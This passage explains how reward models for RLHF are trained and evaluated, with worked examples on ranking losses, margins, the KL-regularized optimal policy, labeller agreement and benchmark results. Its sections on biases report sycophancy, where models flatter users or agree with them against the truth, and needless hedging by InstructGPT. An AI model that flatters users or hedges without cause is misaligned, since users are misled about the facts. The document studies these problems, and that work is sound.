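### Several answers to one prompt

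A labeller who ranks K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass trains the model on it eight times. The researchers stopped the overfitting by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. This also took less computation, because the network had to read each answer only once.

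The Plackett-Luce model treats a whole ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. If r is the reward model's score for an answer, the probability of picking that answer at each step is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the answers still available.

For example, the three flatmate replies in the first section scored 2.1 for the calm opening, 0.6 for the generic tips and −3 for the dirty plates. The probability of picking the calm opening first is 8.17 / (8.17 + 1.82 + 0.05), or 0.81. The probability of then picking the tips over the plates is 0.97. The whole ranking therefore has a probability of about 0.79. With only two answers, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

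*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that labellers sometimes improved the answer they had chosen, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Llama 2's labellers also recorded how much they preferred the answer they chose, on a four-point scale. Meta used these ratings by subtracting a margin m from the difference in scores:

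loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m )

Suppose a labeller rated the calm opening "significantly better" than the generic tips, and the margin for that rating is 3. With scores of 1.2 and 0.3, the loss is now −log σ(0.9 − 3), or about 2.2, compared with 0.34 without the margin. The size of the gradient on each score rises from 0.29 to 0.89. The model already ranks the two answers correctly, but the loss stays high until their scores are well over 3 apart.

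Meta tried a set of small margins and a set of large ones on its helpfulness reward model. The table gives each margin and the resulting accuracy, the percentage of test comparisons in which the model scored the preferred answer higher.

| Labeller's rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
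| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The gain was half a percentage point at best, and margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes. According to the paper, reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in how scores are distributed. A margin also changes what the scores mean, since a score difference of 0.9 no longer corresponds to a 71% preference.

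Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew. Labellers still rated how strongly they preferred one answer, but Meta used these ratings to filter the data, keeping pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarding the rest. *UltraFeedback* (2023) also uses a margin, which is the difference between the two answers' ratings, scaled to at most 1 to keep training stable.

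### What the formula assumes

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number per answer is enough, that preferences are consistent, and that the noise in people's choices depends only on the difference in scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and describes them as "often violated in practice".

A single score is enough if people weigh the good and bad points of an answer consistently. Meta doubted that one model could score both helpfulness and safety well, since the two can conflict, so it trained a separate reward model for each. Policy training still needed a single number, so the designers chose a rule by hand for combining the scores. The final reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the answer looked unsafe, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

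The formula requires the strengths of people's preferences to be consistent, as well as their order. If people prefer A to B 71% of the time and B to C 71% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 0.9. The difference between A and C must then be 1.8, so the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 86% of the time. Real preferences may not fit this pattern, and they can even form a loop. Suppose two thirds of labellers prefer a warm reply to a brief one, two thirds prefer the brief one to a thorough one, and two thirds prefer the thorough one to the warm one. The formula fits these choices best by giving all three replies the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. This loses a clear pattern in people's choices, and collecting more comparisons would not help.

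The plain formula assumes that labellers make mistakes mainly when two answers have similar scores, but a tired labeller can click the wrong button even when one answer is obviously better. At a score difference of 6, one such mistake produces a loss of 6 and pushes the scores together almost as hard as the formula allows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted preference from going above 95% and reduces the loss from the same mistake to about 3.

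Second, the size of a score difference depends on how strongly labellers agree, not on how much the difference between the replies matters. Suppose two replies are identical except that one has a spelling mistake in its last line. Nearly every labeller will choose the clean one, so the model learns a large difference in score, although the mistake hardly matters to the person with the flatmate. A serious error that only one labeller in five notices may produce a small difference.

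The formula can still be useful. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests reading it as a local approximation to a complicated process. But an approximation good enough for ranking answers may not be good enough for training, because reinforcement learning uses the size of the difference between scores as well as which answer scores higher.

### How the score steers the policy

The objective in the first section rewards high scores and penalises distance from the reference policy. Mathematicians can work out exactly which policy makes that objective as large as possible. Rafailov and colleagues give a derivation, and the steps are short. Each prompt can be treated separately, so x is left out here. The objective for one prompt is a sum over all possible answers:

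Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) )

The expression under π(y) is positive, but it doesn't add up to 1 over all answers, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own total, Z, makes it one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

With this substitution, the objective becomes

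β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so only the second term can change. KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when that term is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Under this best policy, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference policy writes only the calm opening or the generic tips, with equal probability. Dividing the probability of the calm opening by that of the generic tips cancels the total Z and leaves odds of e^(0.9/β) to 1 in favour of the calm opening.

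| KL coefficient β | Odds in favour of the calm opening | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 8,100 to 1 | 0.9999 |

In the middle row, where β = 0.5, the table's policy scores 0.93 on the objective. A policy that stays at 50–50 scores 0.75, and one that always writes the calm opening scores 0.85 because the penalty cancels much of its gain in reward.

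At β = 1, the policy writes the calm opening as often as labellers would prefer it, which is 71% of the time. Smaller values of β exaggerate the preference. At β = 0.1, the policy behaves as though the difference in scores were 9, and it almost never writes a reply that three in ten labellers would have preferred. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that this is one reason why reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. They say the algorithm is working correctly, since the best policy under this objective is a narrow one. At β = 0.001, they find that the best policy has effectively a single answer.

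The comparisons don't determine what constant to add to a prompt's scores, but Rafailov and colleagues show that this constant doesn't affect the best policy. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt multiplies Z and each response's unnormalised probability by the same factor, which cancels. Multiplying the scores by ten, however, has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so whether a given β is large or small depends on the scale of the scores.

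The formula contains only the reference policy, the score and β, so if training reached the optimum, using PPO or another algorithm would make no difference. This lends some support to the claim that the result depends more on the score than on the algorithm. The reference policy still affects the result. If the calm opening had started out a thousand times less likely than the tips, its final probability would be only 0.6% at β = 0.5, but 89% at β = 0.1. With a small enough β, a high score can make an answer common even if the reference policy almost never gave it.

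Real training doesn't reach this optimum. Z is a sum over every possible answer, and there are too many to compute, so developers approach the optimum in small steps with an algorithm such as PPO. They also stop early. Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models for only 200 to 400 steps, with coefficients of 0.01 or 0.005 depending on model size, and used separate tests to decide when to stop. Researchers can approximate the best policy without any training by sampling many answers from the reference policy and reweighting them with the formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with 8,192 answers per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to derive DPO, which a later section explains.

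Even so, the formula shows which way training pushes, and it magnifies errors in the score just as it magnifies real preferences. Suppose two replies to the flatmate question are equally good and equally likely at first, and one of them uses bullet points. If the reward model scores them equally, the best policy keeps them at 50–50 whatever the coefficient. If it instead scores the bulleted reply 0.3 too high, it predicts that 57% of labellers will prefer the bullet points, instead of the true 50%. A test of its accuracy would hardly reveal such a small error. But at β = 0.1 the best policy uses bullet points 95% of the time, and at InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02 the odds are about three million to one. If the reward model makes the same error on other prompts, nearly every answer will have bullet points, although labellers never preferred them.

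## How faithfully does the score reflect human judgement?

A score can be wrong because the reward model predicts labellers' choices badly, or because it accurately predicts their choice of a worse answer. Testing the model on more choices by the same labellers can reveal only the first problem.

### How often labellers agree

Two labellers choosing the better of two answers disagree on roughly a quarter to a third of comparisons. If they each picked at random, they would disagree on half. The table gives figures from three early projects. In the last, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model from the AI company Anthropic and chose between two replies at each turn.

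| Project | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (summaries) | Labellers and researchers | 77% |
| | Two researchers | 73% |
| | Two labellers | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues (varied prompts) | Two labellers who produced training data | 73% |
| | Two labellers from a separate group | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues (conversations) | Crowdworkers and researchers | about 63% |

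High agreement may partly reflect how well labellers learned the researchers' taste. In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore showed new labellers which summaries the researchers had chosen and why, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the people who performed worst. Ouyang and colleagues also selected labellers partly for agreeing with researchers. Learning the researchers' taste can't fully explain the agreement, though, because a separate group in Ouyang's study took no screening test, and its members agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened labellers did.

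Bai and colleagues chose their regular workers for the quality of their writing and conversations, and did not filter them by agreement. They found that choosing between replies got harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so the workers who raised difficult topics often had the lowest agreement scores.

Some disagreement comes from things people overlook. Stiennon and colleagues found that two researchers agreed on 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The discussions may have brought out errors that one researcher had missed, or one may have deferred to the other.

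Agreement between people is no higher in more recent studies. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, 16 annotators with university degrees compared pairs of answers, and their agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% depending on the type of task. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers from AI assistants. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance, the average worker's agreement with the mean of the others was 0.32. OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.58 for agreement with the human mean, and when it differed from the workers, the researchers tended to agree with o3.

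### What the instructions asked for

Labellers' choices also depend on what researchers tell them to look for. Stiennon's labellers received a list of qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post and ending with whether it matched the post's style. The researchers gave them no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and told them they would learn this with practice.

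Ouyang and colleagues defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps them with their task. For example, it should be clear, answer the question the user meant to ask, and not ramble. When labellers produced the training data, they had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those qualities. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones labellers used to judge the finished policy.

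Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, but told them that "lying isn't helpful" and warned in the longer instructions that the model often made up websites. Workers still often preferred replies containing links that didn't work, although they could easily have checked the links by clicking on them.

### The ceiling on accuracy

If labellers disagree, no reward model can match all of their choices. The highest agreement a model could reach depends on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons.

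Suppose 84% of labellers would choose the calm opening about the flatmate over the generic tips. The probability that two random labellers agree, by both choosing the opening or both choosing the tips, is 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. A perfect reward model would score the opening higher and so match 84% of labellers. If every comparison were like this, a reward model could reach 84% accuracy even though two labellers would agree only about 73% of the time.

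Suppose instead that labellers are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 54%. Agreement is still 73% (0.46 + 0.54/2). No model can be right more than half the time on the evenly split comparisons, so the highest possible accuracy is also 73%. For any other pattern with the same agreement, the highest possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups used in training. The models were about as good at predicting a labeller's choice as another labeller would have been. The highest accuracy a model could reach may have been close to these figures or more than ten points higher. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model was 66.5% accurate on news articles, a kind of text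 it had not been trained on, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

Accuracy also does not measure whether the differences between scores are the right size, and reinforcement learning depends on those sizes. Bai and colleagues tested them by measuring how often labellers preferred the higher-scored reply at each difference in score. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, these rates closely matched the Bradley-Terry formula's predictions. This is good evidence that a score can represent labellers' choices faithfully, at least for replies like those in the training data.

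Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, so they do less harm than the agreement figures might suggest. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when they removed the labels given with less confidence, and did not improve when they left out the workers with poorer agreement. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement would have risen to about 81% if each labeller had independently had the same 28% chance of differing from the researchers on every comparison. So the disagreements were probably concentrated on certain comparisons, either because these were hard or because labellers shared a view that the researchers didn't.

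Mistakes that labellers share don't cancel out, however many labels there are. Nor do real differences in what people want.

### One score for people who want different things

Suppose half the labellers like short replies and half like detailed ones. The table shows how much each group values three replies to the flatmate question. Within each group, people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The last column shows the score a reward model would learn from equal numbers of comparisons from both groups.

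| Reply | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Half a page | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Two pages | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Given a choice between two lines and half a page, 38% of group 1 and 97% of group 2 choose half a page. The average is 67%, which corresponds to a difference in score of 0.73. Half a page also scores 0.73 higher than two pages, so it gets the highest score even though it is neither group's favourite. If all three replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best policy writes half a page about 99.9% of the time.

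Half a page would be a sensible compromise if everyone had to receive the same reply, since both groups value it almost as much as the length they like best. But a chatbot can write a different reply to each person, and a single score doesn't reward it for doing so.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as which group a labeller belongs to. They show that, with hidden context, standard reward model training combines preferences as a voting rule called the Borda count does. This rule ranks an answer by how often it would beat a randomly chosen alternative, averaged over everyone.

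*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to pick an option that would beat every other one head to head. Suppose three of five labellers rank three replies in the order warm, brief, thorough, and the other two rank them brief, thorough, warm. The warm reply beats each of the others by three votes to two, which gives it 6 wins out of 10. The brief reply loses to the warm one by two votes to three but beats the thorough one by five to none, so it has the highest Borda count, with 7 wins out of 10. A reward model trained equally on all these comparisons also gives the brief reply the highest score. Some people would call that unfair to the majority, while others would prefer it because nobody ranks the brief reply last.

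The Borda count also gives too little weight to people who care a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of low-income students who badly need information about Pell Grants, US government grants for students in financial need. To use invented numbers, suppose 80 students gain 1 unit each from an answer without this information, and 20 students gain 10 units each from an answer with it. Including the information does more good overall, by 200 units to 80. But 80% of the students choose the answer without it, and the comparisons don't record how much each student cares.

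*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models do when the better answer depends on the person. Its 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society come from a dataset that also records what each person wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met these personal criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters scored the first kind above 4.8 out of 5 on average for meeting the criteria and the second kind below 1.5, but rated both highly for general quality.

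A reward model choosing at random would be right 50% of the time. Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, at 72% to 76% depending on the subject. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading model of the usual single-score kind, got between 67% and 72%. These figures need care because the models received no information about the person in the main test. The models still beat chance, which Ma and colleagues attribute to an overlap between personal criteria and what most people like. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness against about 4.9 for the chosen ones. Gemini-3-Flash may also have had an advantage in judging answers it had written itself.

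Ma and colleagues report that adding a person's past questions directly to the input made standard reward models less accurate, because the models had never been trained to use this history. Models designed for personalisation did no better than ordinary ones, and one had an accuracy close to chance.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues examined how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on the StackExchange websites determined which technical answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, following instructions to make one better and the other worse.

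Training made answers longer in every case. To separate length from other qualities, the researchers grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the score rose within each band. They also repeated the training without a reward model, rewarding answers only for how close they came to a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
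| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the rise in score within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the rise in score came from longer answers. A reward based only on length also did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. Language models judged the answers and may themselves favour long ones, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the length reward did, yet won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

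They trace the problem mainly to the reward models. In the data, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, but on WebGPT the correlation between score and length was 0.72. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that length no longer predicted the preferred answer, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On the other two datasets, balancing reduced accuracy by about seven or eight points but left it well above chance.

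A longer answer can be more useful, so some preference for length is reasonable. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for only about five percentage points of their policy's win rate against human-written summaries, which was still about 65% after they controlled for it. But their reward model favoured length more than people did. The researchers asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. Across all edits, people preferred the edited version 84% of the time and the reward model 83%. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 63%.

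### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied the effect of tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They told several language models to answer the same kinds of request either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 5, a second marked errors in them, and a third rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers then carefully checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

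Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality ratings. This alone doesn't show a bias, since good answers may tend to sound confident. The factual errors people marked are stronger evidence of one. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They also found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

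Hosking and colleagues compared overall ratings with ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A single rating may therefore hide factual errors, which take the most effort to check.

Reward models can also learn to favour fluent answers that contain mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and detailed but contained mistakes, including that there are 270 electors in total (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The reward models strongly preferred the second. People had written both replies, so they were unlike the model-written ones in the training data, but the reward models showed the same preference for the other confidently mistaken replies in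 this test.

Instructions can push labellers towards hedging. Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to reward humility about what can be known, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged for no good reason. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure. The researchers suspect the reward model had learned to favour hedging.

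### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for its source in preference data. They used the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Bai and colleagues' project, and described each pair of replies by 23 features. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal.

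Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. The effect was modest, and people also preferred truthful replies, other things being equal. A sycophantic reply is therefore most likely to be chosen when the labeller can't tell that it is wrong.

Later work has narrowed this finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded replies in HH-RLHF and two other datasets for how much they validated the user, taking into account whether the user's claim was sound. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied and the difference varied between datasets. The difference was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. The data therefore don't favour flattery in general, but they can on some topics and with some ways of collecting labels.

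A small bias of this kind still matters because training can magnify it. A later section describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became far too agreeable. Labellers may also find the bias hard to correct. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Errors in HH-RLHF

Some labels are simply wrong. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, checked HH-RLHF by having GPT-4 judge each pair of replies four times without using the original label. They sorted the pairs into six types:

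- **Same:** GPT-4 chose the originally preferred reply at least three times.
- **Opposite:** GPT-4 chose the originally rejected reply at least three times.
- **Vague:** GPT-4 chose each reply twice.
- **Toxic:** the preferred reply was toxic.
- **Repetitive:** the two replies were identical.
- **Empty:** one of the replies was blank.

Identical and blank replies are clearly faults in the data. The "opposite" pairs are less clearly faults, because GPT-4 has its own biases and researchers agreed with the original crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Some of these pairs are probably matters of taste.

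Liu and colleagues kept the "same" and "opposite" pairs as a cleaned test set and used it to check earlier reward models. On its mixed section, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy ranged from 46% for Beaver-7B to 80% for Starling-34B. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, Beaver-7B scored only 25%. Reversing its choices there would give 75%, so it may have been trained to measure something that conflicts with helpfulness. Anyone who used it to measure helpfulness without checking would have rewarded the wrong replies. The cleaned set also favours reward models whose choices resemble GPT-4's, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4 as much as agreement with people.

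### RewardBench 2

Because people disagree so often, some tests of reward models avoid preferences and use answers that are clearly right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Most prompts have four answers, only one of which is right. The reward model passes if it gives that answer the highest score, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing.

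The test covers six domains, and Malik and colleagues decided which answers were right in different ways:

- **Factuality:** avoiding made-up facts and other errors. Two language models had to agree on whether each answer was accurate.
- **Precise instruction following:** obeying a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. A program checked this.
- **Maths:** problems from school to university level, with every answer checked by hand.
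- **Safety:** complying with or refusing requests that might be harmful, judged against written criteria.
- **Focus:** staying on topic. The wrong answers responded to a slightly altered version of the prompt.
- **Ties:** questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

In the ties domain, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose "red" and "green" are right answers and "brown" is wrong, and the model scores them 2.0, 1.4 and 1.1. The order is correct, but red scores 0.6 above green, while green scores only 0.3 above brown. Training on these scores would push a policy more strongly towards always answering "red" than from "brown" to "green".

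The table shows five of the models that Malik and colleagues tested in 2025. The two Skywork models output a single score, and the other three are language models prompted to judge answers.

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Maths | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
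| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 72.9 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

The model with the best average had 8 billion parameters, so a small network trained specifically to score answers could beat much larger general-purpose models of the time. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher in maths.

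All five models scored lowest on precise instructions. The best score, 66.3, is better than it looks next to the pairwise accuracies earlier in this section, because the right answer had to beat three others instead of one. A model that scored the right answer above each wrong one 87% of the time, independently, would rank it first about 66% of the time. Even so, the best model failed on about a third of these prompts, although a short program could have found the right answer.

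Chang and colleagues used the fourth model in the table to train Rufus-Air. Its score of 50 on precise instructions fits their decision to keep instruction-following prompts out of the training stage that used it, and its 96.4 on focus fits their use of it for open-ended requests. But a high score on RewardBench 2 mostly shows that a model can recognise correct and relevant answers, and is weak evidence of whether its choices between two good answers match people's. The next section covers whether accuracy on such a test predicts the results of training.

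## How much of the result depends on the reward model?

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that RLHF's success "critically depends on the quality of the reward model". *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) places the reward model "at the core of RLHF". Both papers also describe reward models that did well on accuracy tests but trained policies badly, so RLHF's dependence on the reward model can't simply mean that a more accurate one gives a better policy.

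In the reinforcement learning stage, human judgement affects the policy only through the reward model's score. Two reward models whose scores matched on every answer would therefore produce the same policy, apart from chance, even if they were trained on very different data.

Swapping one reward model for another may change little, because the ones a developer would seriously consider may score most answers alike. The result also depends on the starting model and the KL coefficient, which appear alongside the score in the formula for the best policy. In practice, it depends on the prompts, the algorithm and when developers stop training as well. If the starting model almost never writes a good answer to some kind of prompt, there is rarely one for the reward model to score highly.

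A fair test therefore changes the reward model, leaves everything else alone, and compares the effect with that of changing something else.

### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Ivison, Wang and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), though on models that are now old. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks covering factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8 across these categories.

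They began with the preference data, using DPO because it takes less compute. Across 14 datasets, the average score after training ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The two worst datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from different models. Training on them improved instruction following but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with one and 58.1 with the other. The best dataset was a version of UltraFeedback in which a language model had scored each answer separately for several qualities and the researchers averaged the scores. HelpSteer, which has only about 9,000 comparisons but scores each quality separately, did as well as HH-RLHF, which has about 159,000.

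Ivison and colleagues then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same labelled data for both.

| Preference data | Average after DPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher every time, but only by 0.7 points on average. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse on truthfulness (2.5). The PPO models were much more likely to write out their working on a maths problem, which may explain the gain in reasoning.

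They then compared four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets that included it. They used each one to train the same policy with PPO on the same prompts. In the table, RewardBench is the predecessor of RewardBench 2 and tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The best-of-16 column gives the improvement over the starting model on the benchmarks that call for long answers. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judges the policy's answers better than another model's.

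| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The three improved reward models beat the first one on both direct tests, sometimes by wide margins. After PPO, the averages were all between 61.6 and 62.8. Only the 70B model trained on UltraFeedback raised the average, and most of that gain came from maths.

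However, the average may understate the reward model's effect, because many of the 11 benchmarks measure abilities that preference training hardly changes. In the comparison of datasets, for example, factuality stayed within about a point whatever the data. AlpacaEval 2 is closer to what people mean by helpfulness, and there the 70B mixture model gained 5.5 points over the smallest reward model. The language models that judge such contests have biases, as the last section described, but a gain of that size is hard to call marginal.

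Changing the prompts had little effect on the overall average. When Ivison and colleagues added maths and coding prompts to the PPO stage, the average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of the four reward models. Prompts mattered more for a narrow goal: with prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70B reward model, the GSM8K score rose from 46 to 62. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's, perhaps because it could not reliably score answers to unfamiliar questions.

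Ivison and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Some of their results don't fit neatly into that order. When they repeated the recipe on Llama 3 8B, a newer base model, it averaged 61.3 after supervised fine-tuning alone, almost as high as the best 13B model after PPO. Their ranking leaves out the starting model, which belongs near the top. In the same set of runs, adding the maths and coding prompts cut the average from 65.8 to 58.9, and the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. Something may have gone wrong in that single run, but the effect was larger than that of any change of reward model.

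### Does "data matters most" count against the claim?

The ranking, which puts data first and the reward model third, understates how much the result depends on the reward model. Apart from supplying prompts, the preference data is used in PPO only to train the reward model. The five PPO results in the first table therefore come from five different reward models, and they range from 55.9 to 62.2. Ivison and colleagues measure the effect of the reward model only by making it larger or adding more data to a dataset that was already good.

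On this reading, the result depends heavily on what the reward model has learned and less on its size. This fits the claim that the outcome depends on the quality of the score, but it counts against the narrower idea that developers can get a better policy by making the reward model larger or raising its leaderboard rank.

Two things weaken even this support. First, DPO has no separate reward model, yet its results have the same 6.3-point spread as the PPO results. Good data helps with either method, so the spread is evidence that the human (or machine) judgements matter, whether or not they reach the policy through a reward model. Second, each PPO run took its prompts from its own dataset, so the prompts changed along with the reward model. Changing prompts moved the 13B average by less than a point, which suggests they explain little of the spread. But more than half of those altered prompts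 still came from UltraFeedback, and switching entirely to StackExchange questions is a bigger change. A cleaner experiment would train every policy on the same prompts and vary only the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Larger reward models showed a clearer benefit in a newer test. In their work on Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The models' RewardBench scores rose from 92.0 for the smallest to 95.2 for the largest. The researchers then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

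The policy trained with the largest reward model had the best ArenaHard score after adjustment for style features such as length and formatting. It also scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025 than the policy trained with the smallest reward model. On coding, the choice of reward model changed the score by less than a point.

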